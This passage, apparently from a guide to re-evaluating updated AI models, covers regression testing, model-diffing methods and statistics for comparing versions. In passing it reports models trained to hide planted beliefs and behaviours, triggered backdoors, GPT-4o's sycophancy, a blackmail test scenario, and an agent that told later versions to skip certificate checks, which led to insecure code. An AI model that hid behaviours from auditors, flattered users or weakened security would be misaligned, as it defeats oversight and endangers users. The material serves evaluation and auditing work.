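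OpenAI did address dangerous capabilities this time. It continued to treat the model as high risk in biology and chemistry and kept the matching safeguards. That decision required no new test, since the worst outcome is unnecessary caution. For cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, OpenAI needed evidence that the risk was still below the high level, and it relied on evaluations of near-final checkpoints.

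The GPT-5.1 addendum contains no results on factual accuracy, so readers can't tell whether October's small decline continued. Neither addendum gives a score for sycophancy, although OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update to test for it. OpenAI may have run both tests without publishing the results. Neither addendum reports any testing by outside evaluators.

### A practical selection

An evaluator with limited time can build a re-test from four groups of tests. The first is a frozen regression suite, a set of tests that the evaluator runs on every version with the same prompts, settings and grader. It should contain at least one test for each conclusion in the original report, including those with no obvious link to the change. Zhou suggests questions with known answers, prompts that invite policy violations, attempts to extract private data, checks for bias and a collection of known attacks.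 Capability tests should leave room for scores to rise, but tests of safe behaviour remain useful even when scores are near the maximum.

A frozen suite becomes less useful over time because questions can leak into training data and models reach the maximum score. When the evaluator replaces a test for these reasons, it should run the new test on both the old and the new model, as OpenAI did in October.

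The evaluator also needs new tests aimed at the change, written once it knows what the developer did. Some should check for the intended effect and others for ways the change could go wrong. For an update that makes a model warmer, a test of the second kind might have a user ask for approval of a bad decision. The evaluator shouldn't pick only cases that the old model failed, because almost any new version would look better on them.

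Every repeat evaluation should include tests for past failures, because fixes can stop working and flaws can persist in later versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent rewrites another's instructions. Some practice tasks used self-signed security certificates, so the first agent added a standing instruction to skip checking whether a website's certificate is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated, harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The evaluator should test several variants of each past failure, since a developer may have fixed the model's response only to the exact prompt in the report.

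The last group is a random sample of the tests that the impact analysis marked as unaffected. All the other choices depend on the evaluator's judgement about what a change could do, and repeating this sample is a check on that judgement. Suppose the evaluator sets aside 200 tests as unaffected, but the update has changed the results of 10. If the evaluator repeats 20 of the 200, chosen at random, there is a 66% chance of including at least one of the 10. With 40 tests, the chance is 90%. These figures assume that each repeated test is large enough to reveal the change.

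The evaluator should draw the sample after the developer has handed over the new version, so that the developer can't prepare for the chosen tests. If a sampled test shows a real change, the reasoning that exempted it was wrong, so the evaluator should correct that result and retest every other finding kept for the same reason.

A random draw from 200 tests would seldom include the expensive ones, so they need to be scheduled separately. An evaluator with three expensive tests, such as an uplift trial, a red-teaming exercise and a long study of autonomous work, could repeat a different one at each update and cover all three by the third update. Even a week of red-teaming on Opus 4.1 would have given Anthropic some direct evidence where it had none.

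## Comparing the old and new model directly

Evaluators choose which tests to repeat by guessing what an update affected. If they have access to both versions, they can also search for differences directly, which researchers call model diffing. They can start by comparing the two models' answers, then compare the models' internal workings if the developer allows it.

### Counting changed answers

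The simplest comparison is to give both versions the same inputs and count how often the outcomes differ. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed AI systems, define a drift rate between one version and the next:

drift rate = probability that the old and new versions give different outcomes on an input

The inputs should resemble those the system will receive in use. In practice, the evaluator estimates the drift rate on a regression suite. The evaluator also decides what counts as an outcome, which could be whether the model answered, refused or passed the request to a person, or whether its answer was right. A coarse outcome hides changes within it. If the evaluator records only that both versions answered a medical question, the drift rate won't show that the new answer gives the wrong dose.

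The drift rate also doesn't show whether the new version is better or worse. To find out, the evaluator needs to count negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Positive flips are the reverse. Suppose an evaluator puts 1,000 questions to both versions and records whether each answer is right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
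| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

Both versions score 90%, but the drift rate is 8%. The 40 negative and 40 positive flips cancel out, so accuracy alone doesn't show the change.

Researchers divide negative flips by different totals, so an evaluator should always give the denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the total number of questions, which gives 4% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the number of questions the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also gives the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, which is 40% in this example.

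One of the flips Sheng and Lu found was on a school maths problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, was better on average but answered $2,925, which is the result of counting the weekday classes once instead of five times.

Safety tests can have the same problem. Two versions that each refuse 98% of harmful requests may comply with a different 2%, so the evaluator should read the requests that one version refused and the other did not.

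A real update can change many more answers than the change in its overall score suggests. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small open-weight models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, while 11.0% of questions got reliably better answers and 10.3% got reliably worse ones. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% of questions got reliably better answers and 12.7% got reliably worse ones. Llama got worse at physics, and Qwen got worse at law.

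Some of the changes counted as reliable could easily be due to chance. For Llama, a shift of two answers in ten was enough to count, but if both versions get a question right half the time, chance alone produces a shift that large in about half of all comparisons. Larger shifts are more convincing, and about 15% of all questions for Llama and 24% for Qwen shifted by at least four answers in ten.

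Comparing single answers is less dependable than comparing repeated runs. Cacioli also compared one answer per question from each Llama version, with randomness switched off. This missed 42% of the questions on which the repeated runs showed a change, and the repeated runs failed to confirm a quarter of the changes it found.

Evaluators could save work if they knew in advance which answers would flip. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on five updates to open-weight models and found that none worked best in every case. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions. On code and harder maths, comparing how likely each version was to write the same answer helped more often. Evaluators therefore still have to run the questions on both versions, for small updates as much as for large ones. *MUSCLE* (2024), which covers older models, reports more negative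 flips where the overall gain was smaller.

### Changing the input slightly

An evaluator can also alter inputs and compare how often the old and new models respond as they should. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that does this for classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. The tool adds stray spaces, typing errors or capital letters, which should leave the category the same, and makes some changes that should affect it, such as inserting "not". It compares the models only on examples that both classified correctly before the changes.

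In a pilot, Hossain and colleagues retrained a classifier, then trained a smaller model to imitate it, then stored the smaller model's weights at lower precision. Across these three updates, Alteron made 81 comparisons and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under the tool's settings. All 16 involved superficial changes such as spaces and typing errors.

In one case, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46.5% to 72.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but made it more sensitive to extra spaces. Among the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, the share that kept the same classification when extra spaces were added fell from 69.1% to 44.7%.

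The pilot covered only four versions of a type of classifier far simpler than a modern chatbot, and only eight people took part in the study of whether users could understand the reports. Chatbots are also harder to test this way because their answers don't fall into fixed categories. The approach should still work for refusals, since an evaluator can add a typo to a harmful request and check whether the new version refuses as reliably as the old one.

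### Searching for differences nobody predicted

Flips and altered inputs reveal changes only in the outcomes the evaluator chose to record. Other methods use a language model to read both versions' answers and describe how they differ.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, give both versions 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". It then uses another 500 prompts to measure how often each behaviour appears and check whether it is attributed to the right model.

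The method needs only ordinary access to both models. Kempf and colleagues tried it on a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice and found that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of the second set of prompts (about 17), but always in the fine-tuned model's answers. The method also revealed undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The preview version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version.

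The method missed the hidden behaviour of another model, which researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user was a woman. It found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers. Kempf and colleagues don't consider such methods ready to serve as a safety audit on their own.

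A search that produces many hypotheses will include some that fit the data only by chance. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) therefore test each hypothesis on answers that were not used to form it. A language model is given the hypothesis and one answer, but not which version produced the answer, and scores which version the answer fits better. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

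Pope and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas and comparing it with the same model without those instructions. The method identified the persona in every run, though only about 65% of the topics they tried revealed it. A persona affects most of what a model writes, so identifying it was easier than finding a rare behaviour.

The number of confirmed differences is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Pope and colleagues tested the method on a model trained to imitate another's reasoning and on one whose stored facts they had edited. On one set of prompts, it confirmed 108 of 135 hypotheses for the reasoning model and 41 for the edited one. But on another set, it confirmed about 25 of 50 for the reasoning model and 37 for the edited one.

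### Subtracting activations

A fine-tune can change a model's internal workings in ways that rarely affect its answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for traces of a fine-tune in these numbers:

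1. They ran the model from before and after the fine-tune on 10,000 texts unrelated to the training.
2. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the old model's activations in the middle layer from the new model's.
3. They averaged the differences over all the texts. Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out, which leaves any constant shift.
4. They translated the average into the words it was most closely associated with. They also added it to the new model's activations while the model was writing, to exaggerate the effect of the fine-tune.

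One test model had developed a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. With the difference added, it wrote about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

Minder and colleagues then gave the activation results to an AI agent, which could also put five prompts to each model. The agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 narrow fine-tunes. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For more detailed descriptions, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

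These high rates apply only to narrow fine-tunes, whose training examples all have something in common. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad topic. Ordinary training for chat left few or no detectable traces. Developers usually train on varied data, so most updates are probably closer to these harder cases.

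Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) had more success with mixed data in *Diff Mining*. They compare logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before choosing one. They run both versions on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the old version to the new, then count how often each token appears in the lists. Suppose that after the words "The train leaves at", the score for "cake" rises from −6 to −3. Neither version would write "cake" there, but if its score also rises in other unrelated texts, the fine-tune probably involved baking.

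This method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had 52 planted beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and had been trained further to hide them. It found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models favour recipes containing it. The choice of texts affected the results. Colour words related to a belief about Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual texts.

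A third is a good result for a single automatic pass, but it overstates what an evaluator would learn. The researchers could match words to a list of the planted beliefs, whereas an evaluator who saw only "chocolate" would have to work out what the model believed about it. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit.

Detection rates also depend on how researchers made the test models. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, reports that the models often disclosed these behaviours when asked directly, until the researchers trained them not to.

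### Crosscoders

Subtracting activations gives one overall shift, but an update may change many things. A crosscoder is meant to separate these changes by learning one set of features for both models. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, such as apologies or share trading. The crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text, picks a small number of active features, and reconstructs each model's activations from those features. Training adjusts the features until the reconstructions are close to the originals.

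Each feature ends up with two lists of numbers, one for each model, which describe how it contributes to that model's activations. Their lengths show how strongly the feature belongs to each:

old model's share = length for old model / (length for old model + length for new model)

A share near 0.5 means both models have the feature. If the lengths are 0.1 for the old model and 1.9 for the new one, the old model's share is 0.05, so the feature belongs mainly to the new model. An evaluator would then read the texts that most activate the feature, and strengthen or weaken it while the model generates text to see whether the behaviour changes.

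Crosscoders can wrongly assign a shared feature to one model, so the evaluator sees a difference that doesn't exist. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) mentions two ways a common training method causes this error. In shrinkage, training pushes a feature's length for one model towards zero even though the model still uses the concept. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in the two models. A newer training method, which sets how many features can be active, is less prone to these errors.

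Crosscoders can also miss real changes. They are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and capturing a rare feature from a narrow fine-tune improves reconstruction little, so they use their capacity for common features that both models share. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) raises a similar concern about hidden behaviours that appear only when triggered.

Kassem and colleagues address the problem by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and by reserving 80% of its features for things the models don't share. They report that it found features responsible for the trained behaviour in ten small fine-tuned models, where older crosscoders failed. It did about as well as subtracting one model's activations from the other's. The fine-tunes were again narrow, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary updates.

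A crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures, whose activations an evaluator can't directly subtract. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes crosscoders trained on 100 million pairs of activations each, including one that compares a Llama model with a Qwen model. This could help when a developer's next release has a new architecture, but the method still needs rigorous validation.

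### Why comparison can't replace re-testing

Outside evaluators can rarely use the internal methods. Subtracting activations and training a crosscoder require access to the model's internals, and Diff Mining requires scores for every possible next token, neither of which black-box access provides. A developer could run the comparison and share the results, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer on one more point. Most evaluators can therefore only compare the models' answers, and may miss changes like the hidden assumption about the user's gender.

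A difference can also be harmless, like Gemini's extra tables, or an improvement, like a positive flip. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that decision can be wrong even when people notice the change, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

The most serious limitation is that a comparison doesn't reveal flaws the two versions share. In the example with 1,000 questions, both versions got the same 60 wrong, and none of these count as flips. Alteron excludes such cases deliberately. If the airline's assistant promised an invalid refund before its friendliness training and still does, a comparison would show no change in that answer. The same is true of any dangerous behaviour that the original evaluation missed and the new version still has.

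Comparing the new model with an older version helps to catch small changes that add up, and can also reveal shared flaws that arose after that version. Minder and colleagues found some support for this when they compared fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training. The agent identified the fine-tune about as well as it did when comparing models from immediately before and after fine-tuning. But a comparison with any older version will miss a flaw that was there from the start.

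Comparing the two models therefore can't replace re-testing. To state that a model's hacking ability is below some level, an evaluator has to measure it, because a change in how the new version answers security questions doesn't show how well it can hack. Finding no differences isn't enough either, because these methods missed many of the behaviours that researchers had planted.

Comparison is more useful for deciding what to test. An evaluator can compare the models' answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts without knowing what the update affected. This might have revealed GPT-4o's flattery before launch, since the flattery appeared in everyday conversations. The evaluator can make this comparison before choosing which tests to repeat, then write new tests for any worrying difference. For example, if 3.4% of the new model's answers contain harmful advice that the old version didn't give, the evaluator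 should test financial and medical questions in depth, even if the developer described the update as a change of tone.

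## How many trials a comparison needs

A language model's answers are partly random, and any test contains only a few of the requests people might make. A new version can therefore score worse than the old one by chance, and a real decline can leave the score unchanged. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing such tests, warns that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The number of trials largely determines how small a change an evaluator can detect.

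### Failures that never appeared

If a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations contain no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is the 95% upper limit:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean conversations, the limit is 1%. The airline's evaluator failed in all 200 attempts to obtain another passenger's booking, and can therefore claim only that fewer than 1.5% of such attempts would succeed. For very small samples, the exact limit is a little lower than 3/n. METR ran its blackmail scenario ten times with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ten clean runs are compatible with a blackmail rate of up to 26% in that scenario.

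Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.1 used 1,160 simulated conversations per model. If a behaviour appeared in none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 0.26%, or about one conversation in 390. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would not appear in any of the 1,160 about 89% of the time (0.9999^1160). Anthropic would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it.

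These figures may be optimistic, because the conversations were not fully independent. The auditor model built them from 290 seed instructions, so an average of four conversations shared each scenario. If conversations that shared a scenario always had the same result, the audit would amount to 290 independent trials. The limit would then be about 1%, and the audit would miss the one-in-10,000 behaviour 97% of the time. The true figures probably lie between these and the earlier ones.

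Grouped questions can make a score much less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error measures the typical size of chance errors in a score. For one model, it was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

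The limits also apply only to conversations like those tested. Anthropic focused on extreme scenarios and warns that the absolute scores depend heavily on which scenarios the auditor ran. It considers the differences between models more informative.

### Two results for Claude Opus 4.1

The addendum for Opus 4.1 contains one comparison that supports a clear conclusion and one that supports almost none.

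The share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 97.27% (± 0.43) for Opus 4 to 98.76% (± 0.29) for Opus 4.1. That is an improvement of 1.49 points, with an error of 0.52 points (the square root of the sum of the two squared errors). Anthropic doesn't say whether its errors are standard errors or 95% ranges. The 95% range for the improvement is 1.0 to 2.0 points if they are 95% ranges and 0.5 to 2.5 if they are standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation either way. Anthropic had refreshed some of the prompts since it first tested Opus 4, so the comparison is sound only if both models answered the new set.

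On a set of 35 hacking challenges, Opus 4.1 solved 18 and Opus 4 solved 16. The difference is 5.7 percentage points, but treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from 18 points worse to 29 points better. Knowing which challenges each model solved would hardly help. Even if Opus 4.1 solved the same 16 and two more, two differences would favor the same model by chance half the time.

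The scoring rule adds more noise. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will solve the challenge in 45% of such evaluations, so its result can change from one evaluation to the next with no change in its skill. The rule suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can ever succeed. For comparing versions, the average success rate over all 1,050 attempts would be more informative.

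### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no worse"

On the creative biology test, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 (± 0.09) and Opus 4 scored 0.47 (± 0.09), which Anthropic called comparable. If the errors are 95% ranges and the scores are independent, the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.14. The result doesn't show that the model became more capable, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable increase.

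An ordinary significance test assumes that two versions are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data conflict with it strongly enough. Small evaluations rarely produce such a conflict, so an evaluator who reports "no significant difference" may have asked too few questions.

To support a claim that the new version is no worse, the evaluator needs a non-inferiority test, which reverses the starting assumption. Before testing, the evaluator sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it will accept as "no worse". For example, if the old version fails on 2% of prompts and the margin is half a percentage point, a true failure rate of up to 2.5% would count as no worse. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that the test assumes the new version is worse by more than the margin. The evaluator rejects this assumption only if the upper confidence limit for the worsening is below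 the margin.

| Prompts per version | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | Measured worsening (points) | 95% upper limit for the worsening (points) | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Yes |

With 500 prompts, as in the airline's comparison with last year's model, equal scores are consistent with a failure rate of 3.5%. With 50,000 prompts, the new version is significantly worse than the old one, but the evaluator can still call it "no worse" because the decline is smaller than the margin. A reader who sees only that phrase would not learn of the decline, so the report should state the margin and the measured difference.

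The evaluator can calculate the required number of prompts in advance. If p is the failure rate of both versions,

prompts per version = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin. The test is one-sided because only a worsening matters. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an unchanged version will pass 80% of the time. With a 2% failure rate and a margin of half a percentage point, the evaluator needs about 9,700 prompts per version.

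Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The evaluator also needs roughly four times as many prompts to be equally reliable at passing a version that is truly a quarter of a point worse, because that version is only half as far from the margin.

The margin has to reflect how serious the failure is, so no formula can supply it. A margin of half a percentage point allows 5,000 more failures per million prompts, which might be tolerable for clumsy refusals but unacceptable for instructions on making weapons. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or it could pick one that the new version happens to meet.

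When nobody has agreed on a margin, the evaluator can report how large a change could have gone unnoticed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this for two small open-weight models fine-tuned on medical advice. One test measures how often a model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require. When 75% of the training advice was subtly harmful, Qwen3.5-9B turned them down 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on good advice. The 95% range, from 3.2 points less often to 1.4 points more often, rules out a large decline.

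That result held only while the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower than the version trained on good advice. Asking more questions with reasoning on would have made the first result more precise but would not have revealed this gap. An evaluator who claims a version is no worse therefore has to say which settings the claim covers, and should test each setting that users can choose.

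### Asking both versions the same questions

Evaluators can get a much more precise comparison from a given number of prompts by giving both versions the same ones and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for both versions, and pairing the answers removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, both versions scored 90%, with 40 negative and 40 positive flips. If the versions had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the 95% range for the difference would be ± 2.6 points. With shared questions it is ± 1.8. Miller gives the general formula, in which SE is a standard error and r is the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same question:

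SE of difference = √(SE old² + SE new² − 2 × r × SE old × SE new)

If r is zero, pairing makes no difference. The closer r is to 1, the more of the error cancels out. In the example, r is 0.56.

Successive versions of a model usually agree on most prompts, so testing both on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose again that both versions fail on 2% of prompts and the margin is half a percentage point. If only 1% of outcomes change between versions, half of them in each direction, the evaluator needs about 2,500 shared prompts instead of 9,700 per version. But the evaluator has to estimate the share of changed outcomes beforehand, perhaps from a pilot test, and 2,500 prompts will be too few if more outcomes change than expected.

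When answers are marked right or wrong, only the answers that changed between versions show whether the model has improved. McNemar's test calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as those changes split between gains and losses. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses the test to compare prompts rather than versions, but the arithmetic is the same. Claude Fable 5.1 correctly rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems with one prompt and 18 with another. Four answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. Five coin tosses split at least that unevenly 38% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the second prompt works better.

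Shared tasks also matter when comparing models on a more complicated measure, METR's time horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and about 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% range for the newer model of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The two models can still be compared despite this wide range because, as METR points out, the errors in its measurements are highly correlated. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so if the suite happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, both horizons will be too high.

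When METR removed seven faulty tasks, both models' horizons rose by about 28%, so the newer model's lead stayed at about 18%. The comparison is therefore more dependable than either horizon. It is less certain that the lead is real, because METR gives no range for it and each model's attempts also vary by chance.

A reader can't work out the range for one model's lead over another from the published ranges for each model. METR (2026) calculates those by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and attempts, separately for each model. To get a range for the lead, someone would have to draw the same tasks for both models each time and calculate the ratio of their time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders could try this.

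Evaluators can also reduce noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's 198-question example, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does, so averaging should often help. But ten answers to one question are not ten independent trials, and repetition can't reveal a failure on a topic the test leaves out.

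Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Lowering it changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure, and in some cases makes the average score less precise.

A more accurate grader may also improve a comparison only slightly. In Kaplan's comparisons, the grading model caused only 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from the tested models. With 30 questions in six wordings each, he could detect a change of about 3 points when Qwen gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, which gave it about 63% of the time, the smallest detectable change was 8 to 11 points, because a model near the middle of the scale varies more.

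### False alarms in a long list of tests

A regression suite with 40 tests makes 40 comparisons, so an evaluator that flags every difference significant at the 5% level should expect two false alarms even when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

Kaplan's study compared two samples of answers from each of 40 model configurations on the self-interest questions. Both samples in a pair came from the same model, so the true difference was always zero. The 95% range excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, exactly the number expected by chance.

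Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each test. In Holm's method, the evaluator sorts the p-values, which are the probabilities of results at least as extreme as those observed if nothing has changed. With 40 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, the next below 0.05/39, and so on until one misses its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge* used this correction for 40 tests. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) applies both pairing and a correction to the 15 comparisons among six models, and argues that claims about their ranking need both.

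A strict correction is risky for a safety evaluator because it also hides real declines. The evaluator can use the 5% level as a screen and repeat every flagged test on fresh prompts. If two of the flagged tests are false alarms, an average of only 0.1 would be significant again. The fresh prompts also give a fairer estimate of the size of a change, since a test is more likely to be flagged when chance has exaggerated the difference. In a preliminary run, Kaplan saw a drop of about 18 points in the self-interest test. He chose to study that behaviour partly because of this drop, wrote new questions, and measured a drop of 12 points.

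Claims that a version is no worse raise the opposite problem. If a report makes this claim for all 40 tests and requires every one to pass at the 5% level, it needs no correction for multiple tests, because a version that is unacceptable on any test has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. But if the tests are independent and each has 80% power, an unchanged model would pass all 40 only about once in 7,500 attempts. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly three times as many prompts in every test. It is more practical to make the claim for a few important behaviours and treat the other tests as warnings.

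### Half a point at each release

Small losses can add up over many releases, just as the 1.3-fold gains in effective compute did. If the margin allows each release to be half a percentage point worse than the one before, ten releases can raise a failure rate from 2% to 7% without any of them exceeding the margin.

With 9,700 prompts per version, the test passes a release that is the full half-point worse only 5% of the time, but it passes one that is 0.2 points worse more than 40% of the time. A developer could also adjust a version that failed and submit it again. Ten releases that were each 0.2 points worse would raise the failure rate from 2% to 4%.

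Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a series of updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that didn't control the overall error rate. Two rules designed to control it limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

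The evaluator can limit the total increase across versions by also setting a margin for the comparison with a fixed baseline. With 9,700 prompts per version, an increase from 2% to 4% is about eight times its standard error, so the evaluator would almost certainly detect it.

### Using the same test again

Each time a developer learns whether its model passed, it learns something about the test. The developer can then keep the changes that passed and drop the others until the model suits those particular questions. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much larger a test must be to allow for this.

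They wanted to measure a classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability, which is much stricter than the 5% tests above. If k is the number of possible models that the guarantee has to cover,

test examples = (ln k + ln 10,000) / (2 × 0.01²)

For one model, k is 1 and the test needs about 46,000 examples. For 32 models whose results the developer never sees, k is 32 and the test needs about 63,000. If the developer learns after each model whether it passed, there are 2^32 possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could lead to a different next model. k is then 2^32, and the test needs about 157,000 examples.

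Comparisons between versions need even more examples, but Renggli and colleagues found that small updates need far fewer. If at most 10% of predictions change, 32 comparisons with feedback need 67,000 examples instead of about 640,000. People have to label only the examples where the two versions disagree, which can be about 2,200 for each new version. The researchers' software raises an alarm when a test has reached its planned number of uses. The evaluator then writes a new test and can give the old one to the developer for training and practice.

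These guarantees assume that the developer learns only whether each model passed. An outside evaluator that sends prompts through the developer's interface may reveal the questions to the developer, in which case no formula of this kind applies. The evaluator can limit the damage by keeping some questions unused, reporting failures by category instead of publishing the prompts, and checking whether scores are higher on questions that have become public.

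METR tried such a check on its time-horizon tasks, about 15% of which are public. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by 5% to 10%, sometimes increasing it. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came mostly from a handful of AI research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed.

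METR found no sign that the public tasks had leaked, which would have explained this result. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and simple checks suggested that the model had not memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how strongly a few tasks can affect a horizon. The check didn't settle whether the public tasks had leaked, but it showed that much of the model's measured progress depended on a few tasks.

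### When the test changes

A score can also change because the evaluator altered the test. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the task length at which it crosses 50%. Until March 2026, a software mistake made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less, so applying one factor to every model would not correct old comparisons.

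Suppose METR had published a 10-hour horizon for one model before the correction and a 10-hour horizon for its successor afterwards. The two would look equal, but the older model's corrected horizon might be only 8 hours, which would put the successor 25% ahead.

The curve used to estimate a model's time horizon can make a better model look worse. As an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve that fit the improved results was steeper. An evaluator who compares horizons should therefore also compare success rates on the tasks.

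Shortly before, in January, METR (2026) had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours. This made estimates for recent models more precise, but METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks the suite included. It lists results from the old and new suites separately, which helps readers avoid comparing a model tested on one with a model tested on the other.

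An overall score can hide changes in the test as well as changes in the model. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of videos, where one video in each pair shows something physically impossible. They ran every pair under four settings and counted a pair as inconclusive if the model was right under exactly two. When they fixed a fault in the test software without changing the model's weights, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, but the results for 11 pairs changed.

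Deliberately changing the scoring method while keeping the same model had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points and the results for 214 pairs changed, but the number of pairs the model judged correctly fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because more pairs became inconclusive and were excluded from the total. An evaluator who compared only the two percentages would have wrongly reported that the model had improved.

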